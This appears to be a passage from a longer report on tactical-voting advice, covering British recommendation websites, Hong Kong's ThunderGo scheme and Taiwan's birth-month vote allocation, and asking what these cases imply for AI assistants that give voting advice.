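The blogger Jon Worth compared four tactical-voting sites in 2019 and found that their recommendations differed in 125 of the 632 seats he covered. *Splitting the tactical vote?* (Nicholls and Hayton, 2020) discusses three of the most awkward constituencies, all of which the Conservatives won.

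| Constituency | Labour 2017 | Lib Dem 2017 | Conservative 2019 | Labour 2019 | Lib Dem 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kensington | 42% | 12% | 38% | 38% | 21% |
| Finchley and Golders Green | 44% | 7% | 43% | 24% | 32% |
| York Outer | 37% | 10% | 49% | 31% | 18% |

The advice looks most clearly mistaken in Kensington. Labour already held the seat, but getvoting.org first recommended the Liberal Democrat, Sam Gyimah, and switched to Labour only later in the campaign. Labour lost to the Conservative by 150 votes, so it would have won if 151 of Gyimah's supporters had voted Labour instead. Nicholls and Hayton don't know how many people followed the first recommendation, but they conclude that any influence it had harmed the site's own aim.

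In Finchley and Golders Green, three of five sites correctly recommended the Liberal Democrats as the best-placed challenger, and two made no recommendation. Nearly half of Labour's remaining voters would still have had to switch for the Liberal Democrat to win, and anyone who looked up the 2017 result would have concluded that Labour was the main challenger. In York Outer, getvoting.org also switched its recommendation from the Liberal Democrats to Labour, but this probably made no difference because the two parties' combined vote only about equalled the Conservative's.

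Tactical voting sites often changed their recommendations during the campaign. *Tactical voting sites have spread confusion and animosity*, a newspaper comment piece, complains that getvoting.org changed 83 recommendations in one week, about one in eight, and treats this as an admission that the earlier ones were wrong. That is too harsh, because Liberal Democrat support fell during the campaign and forecasts should follow the polls. But anyone who had already voted by post on the earlier advice couldn't change their vote.

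Nicholls and Hayton think tactical-voting websites are more likely to divide tactical voters than to unite them. They compare coordinating tactical votes to a puzzle set by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two strangers must meet in New York without agreeing on a place. Many people choose the clock at Grand Central Terminal because they expect the other person to think of it too. British tactical voters can coordinate in the same way by using the last election result. Almost half of voters in marginal seats could name the top two parties from that election, many times more than used a tactical-voting website. A website's model adds nothing if it matches the last result, and may split the vote if it doesn't.

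The argument is weaker when the last result is out of date, because everyone may then unite behind a candidate who can't win. It also matters how much the sites disagreed. Hanretty points out that most of them recommended the same party in most seats, and that by the end of the campaign they agreed on many constituencies.

### Britain in 2024 and 2026

By the July 2024 election, The Movement Forward, which ran StopTheTories.Vote, was working with tactical.vote so that the two sites' advice wouldn't clash. The Movement Forward's *2024 UK General Election Results* reports 1.5 million look-ups and 609 recommendations, of which it counts only two as wrong. In both seats, the site recommended a particular party when people could safely have voted for any of the candidates it considered progressive.

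The group evaluated its own advice, which may have been partly self-fulfilling. It also claims to have changed the result in Hendon, which Labour won by 15 votes after more than 1,000 people had checked the advice there. The claim is true if the advice led at least 16 of them to switch to Labour from a party other than the Conservatives. That is plausible, but visitor numbers don't measure how many people switched.

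GetVoting was more selective. It based its advice on a poll of 22,149 people, according to Best for Britain's *GetVoting recommendations published* (2024). Best for Britain's *Tactical vote recommendations launch event* (2025) lists recommendations in 451 seats, including 370 for Labour and 69 for the Liberal Democrats, and none in another 181. Readers still accused it of favouring Labour. Byline Times (2024) describes a dispute over one seat that was a toss-up between Labour and the Greens. The Conservatives had almost no chance of winning there, so a tactical recommendation amounted to an endorsement.

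Miori and Green's *The Most Disproportionate UK Election* uses surveys from before and after the 2024 vote to identify people who voted for a party other than their favourite. People who liked the Liberal Democrats best often voted Labour if they thought Labour was in a close race with the Conservatives, and Labour supporters often voted Liberal Democrat where that party was the challenger. However, many respondents misjudged their own constituency and would have found accurate local advice useful. While 16.5% thought they were in a contest between Labour and the Liberal Democrats, only 1.3% were.

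There is less agreement about how much tactical voting changed the results. Lockwood and Kirkland (2024), in *Tactical voting*, argue that it affected relatively few constituencies, partly because Conservative support had fallen so far that many seats no longer needed a tactical vote. They also point out that Labour's and the Liberal Democrats' national shares both rose slightly, which one might not expect if their supporters were voting for each other's candidates. This second argument is weak, because Labour supporters voting Liberal Democrat in one seat and Liberal Democrats voting Labour in another can cancel out nationally and still change who wins both seats.

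*Determining the Effect of Strategic Voting on Election Results* (2015) found similar rates of strategic voting in 1997 and 2001, but strategic voting changed the outcome in far more seats in 1997. Some strategic voters also abandoned candidates who could have won.

Since 2024, the last election result has become a much poorer guide for tactical voters. Labour and the Conservatives were the top two parties in almost half of all seats in 2024. Survation's *Who's in Second Place?* (2026) describes a model, based on a poll from August and September 2026, in which they are the top two in 10% of seats. YouGov's *What is the tactical voting landscape in September 2026?* (2026) reports more intended tactical voting for Labour than in February.

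Labour had held the seat of Gorton and Denton before a by-election there in February 2026. Under its usual rule, the website tactical.vote would have recommended voting Labour to stop Reform UK, a right-wing party. But an Omnisis poll put the Greens on 33%, Reform on 29% and Labour on 26%. According to The London Economic's *By-election* (2026), tactical.vote set its rule aside and backed the Greens, as did The Movement Forward.

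UK Parliament's *By-election for the constituency of Gorton and Denton on 26 February 2026* (2026) records that the Greens won with 40.6%, ahead of Reform on 28.7% and Labour on 25.4%. The sites had picked the right party, but whether they helped it win is hard to tell. Labour finished within a point of its share in the Omnisis poll, so on those figures few of its supporters switched after the recommendation. But an Opinium poll published days before the vote had Labour level with the Greens, so some Labour supporters may have switched late.

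The parties knew it was important to look like the main challenger. Labour published a chart of the Opinium poll that showed the party one point ahead of Reform but left out the Greens, as Full Fact's *Labour by-election bar chart fails to show poll put them level* explains. The Greens also accused Labour of inventing a tactical voting group for a leaflet, according to JOE's *Greens accuse Labour of inventing fictitious tactical voting group* (2026).

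### Late advice in Hong Kong

In a multi-seat election, tactical advice has to spread votes across candidates as well as concentrate them. Hong Kong elected part of its Legislative Council from multi-seat districts by a form of proportional representation, but in practice most candidate lists competed for a single seat. Wei (2017), in *The Strategic Coordination under Quasi-SNTV*, therefore treats the system as close to the single non-transferable vote, under which each voter chooses one candidate and the candidates with the most votes fill the seats. Extra votes for a candidate who is already winning are wasted because they can't pass to an ally.

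Suppose 100,000 people cast one vote each to fill three seats. A gets 40,000 votes, A's ally B gets 12,000, and their opponents C and D get 25,000 and 23,000, so A, C and D win. If 12,000 of A's supporters switch to B, A has 28,000 votes and B has 24,000, and both win. If 18,000 switch, A falls to 22,000 and loses. Both allies win only if between 11,001 and 16,999 people switch, and supporters can't tell on election day how many others are switching.

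Benny Tai, a legal scholar and a founder of the Occupy Central protest movement, tried to coordinate the pro-democracy camp in Hong Kong's September 2016 election. He first asked its parties to field fewer candidates, aiming to win more than half the seats. When they failed to agree, he turned to the voters. His ThunderGo project polled participants over the messaging app Telegram through a program called Votsonar (Lam 2016, *ThunderGo*). On polling day, the project sent them poll figures and lists of recommended candidates.

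Several days before the vote, seven candidates announced their withdrawal. In a question reproduced in the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ19* (2016), the legislator Elizabeth Quat said reports had attributed this to ThunderGo's poll data. She also relayed complaints that the project had stopped people from voting according to their genuine preferences. The government replied that candidates couldn't formally withdraw after nominations had closed, and left law enforcement agencies to handle any complaints they received.

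Few people seem to have followed the project directly. HKU POP's *數據彙集 frequency Tables (第一次 First survey)*, conducted after the election, found that 21 of 519 respondents (4.0%) said they had voted strategically in response to ThunderGo, while another 9.7% had done so on their own initiative. HKU POP's *數據彙集 frequency Tables (第二次 Second survey)* put the share responding to ThunderGo at 4.6% of 511 respondents. About two million people voted, so 4.0% to 4.6% would be roughly 80,000 to 90,000 followers, though the samples are small enough that the true number could easily be 50% higher.

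Even so, 4% can decide the last seat in a district, and several well-known pro-democracy legislators lost their seats. *'Strategic' voting scheme has Hong Kong's pan-democrats on the brink* (Ng and Cheung, 2016) reports that one of them, Cyd Ho, called the scheme damaging and its poll inaccurate. *Hong Kong Occupy co-founder concedes deficiencies in 'ThunderGo' strategic voting scheme* (Lam, 2016) reports that Tai conceded the scheme had deficiencies and said more people had been willing to take part than he expected.

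The results make it doubtful that ThunderGo alone unseated Ho. Hong Kong's Electoral Affairs Commission recorded 19,376 votes for her on Hong Kong Island. She would have needed another 13,948 to pass Ricky Wong, who also lost. Nathan Law, a young protest leader standing for the first time, won with 50,818. Voters may simply have preferred the newcomers. Hong Kong Free Press' *The kids are alright* (2016) said the protest generation had succeeded beyond anyone's expectations in the election, but called the effect of Tai's plan "unexpectedly disruptive". If the plan did unseat veterans, some of the votes they lost probably helped elect other opponents of the government.

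The clearest case of tactical voting nearly backfiring was in a separate contest for five seats. The whole city formed one constituency for these seats, according to CSES, an international election-survey project. The Democrat James To had led the polls for weeks, and his supporters evidently thought he was safe and switched to a less popular colleague. *Hong Kong's 'King of Votes' in 2012 election scrapes home this time* (Lam, 2016) reports that To only just held off a pro-Beijing candidate for the fifth seat. If a few more supporters had switched, their side's most popular candidate would have lost.

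In the first HKU POP survey, 36% of respondents were dissatisfied with ThunderGo's approach and 15% were satisfied. Most of the rest had no opinion.

### Birth months in Taiwan

Taiwanese parties found a better way to control how many people switch. Taiwan elected most of its legislators by the single non-transferable vote until it changed the system in the 2000s, so a party with several candidates in a district needed to divide its supporters fairly evenly among them.

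Taipei Times (2004) reports that about a week before an election, the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) told supporters in each district which candidate to vote for, based on their month of birth or the end of their identity card number. If the party had four candidates, each was assigned the supporters born in three of the months, or two months if there were six candidates. The DPP called the pattern "Four Seasons Red", after a folk song, and ten of its candidates in Taipei used it in 2004.

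Assigning supporters to candidates by birthday randomises the advice without a computer. If 100,000 supporters follow it and births are spread evenly over the year, each of four candidates gets about 25,000 votes, and chance will usually shift a candidate's total by only a hundred or two. Users of an assistant's lottery could ask again for a different answer, but these supporters can't, because their birthdays don't change. Everyone can also see that the same rule applies to all supporters.

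If only some supporters follow the party's instructions, that is less of a problem than it was in Hong Kong. Suppose 19,000 votes are enough to win a seat, and that without instructions 50% of the party's supporters would vote for its most popular candidate, 25% for the second, 15% for the third and 10% for the fourth. The table shows how many of the four would win.

| Party's supporters | Nobody follows the instructions | Half follow | Everyone follows |
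|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 70,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the party has 100,000 supporters, it does better the more of them follow its instructions, and too much compliance can't hurt it. The method can backfire if the party overestimates its support. With only 70,000 supporters, full compliance gives each of its four candidates 17,500 votes, and all four lose. The party therefore has to forecast its total vote instead of guessing how many people will comply, and polls measure the total vote more directly.

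Compliance is hard to measure because ballots are secret, so nobody can check whether a supporter born in April voted for the candidate the party assigned to that month. An even spread of votes among a party's candidates is some evidence that supporters followed instructions, but equally popular candidates would also produce an even spread.

### How far these cases apply to AI assistants

The campaigns suggest that a shared recommendation can move several percentage points of the vote to a candidate, even if only around one voter in twenty uses it directly. But each campaign worked for one side and named one candidate, or one rule for choosing a candidate, in each district, so its followers all helped the same side. An assistant that helps everyone will advise opposing groups, and the effects of that advice will partly cancel out. The Russian 7% and the British 4.5 points are therefore not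 good estimates of the effect assistants would have.

The effects also will not cancel out exactly. In Britain in 2024, Miori and Green found plenty of tactical voting between Labour and the Liberal Democrats but very little between the Conservatives and Reform, although 72% of Reform's supporters ranked the Conservatives second and 52% of Conservatives ranked Reform second. In many seats that Labour gained, the Conservatives and Reform together won more votes than Labour. The British websites served only the left. An assistant open to both sides might have helped the right more, because right-wing voters had more unused opportunities to vote tactically.

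People may follow an assistant's advice more or less often than voters followed these campaigns' recommendations. People who visit a site called StopTheTories.Vote already know whom they want to stop, and many only want to know which candidate to vote for. Someone who asks an assistant may be less committed. But a personal answer may be more convincing than a postcode search, and it can account for differences between voters that a single recommendation per district has to ignore. For example, any site that recommended Labour gave the wrong advice to a Liberal Democrat who disliked Labour more than the Conservatives.

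Public advice, like that of the British websites, is easier to check than private advice. Critics immediately saw and attacked getvoting.org's recommendation in Kensington. Worth could compare the websites seat by seat, and two of them later agreed to avoid contradicting each other. An AI company could allow similar scrutiny of its assistant's private advice by publishing the forecast the assistant uses in each district, with a record of changes.

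An assistant could easily copy Taiwan's method, since it needs only the user's month of birth. The method suits voters who like several candidates of the same party about equally. It is much less suitable for a push-over vote, where people born in certain months would have to vote for their last choice. DPP supporters also trusted their party's instructions and could hear them in public, while users of rival assistants might get different rules.

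Researchers could learn more from an experiment than from another comparison of this kind. For *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues ran two experiments during the 2024 British campaign, one with a survey panel and one inside a working voting advice application. A similar trial could offer a random half of its volunteers tactical advice from an assistant and later ask all of them how they voted. This would measure how often people follow private advice, but not how that advice affects an election in which everyone can ask for it.
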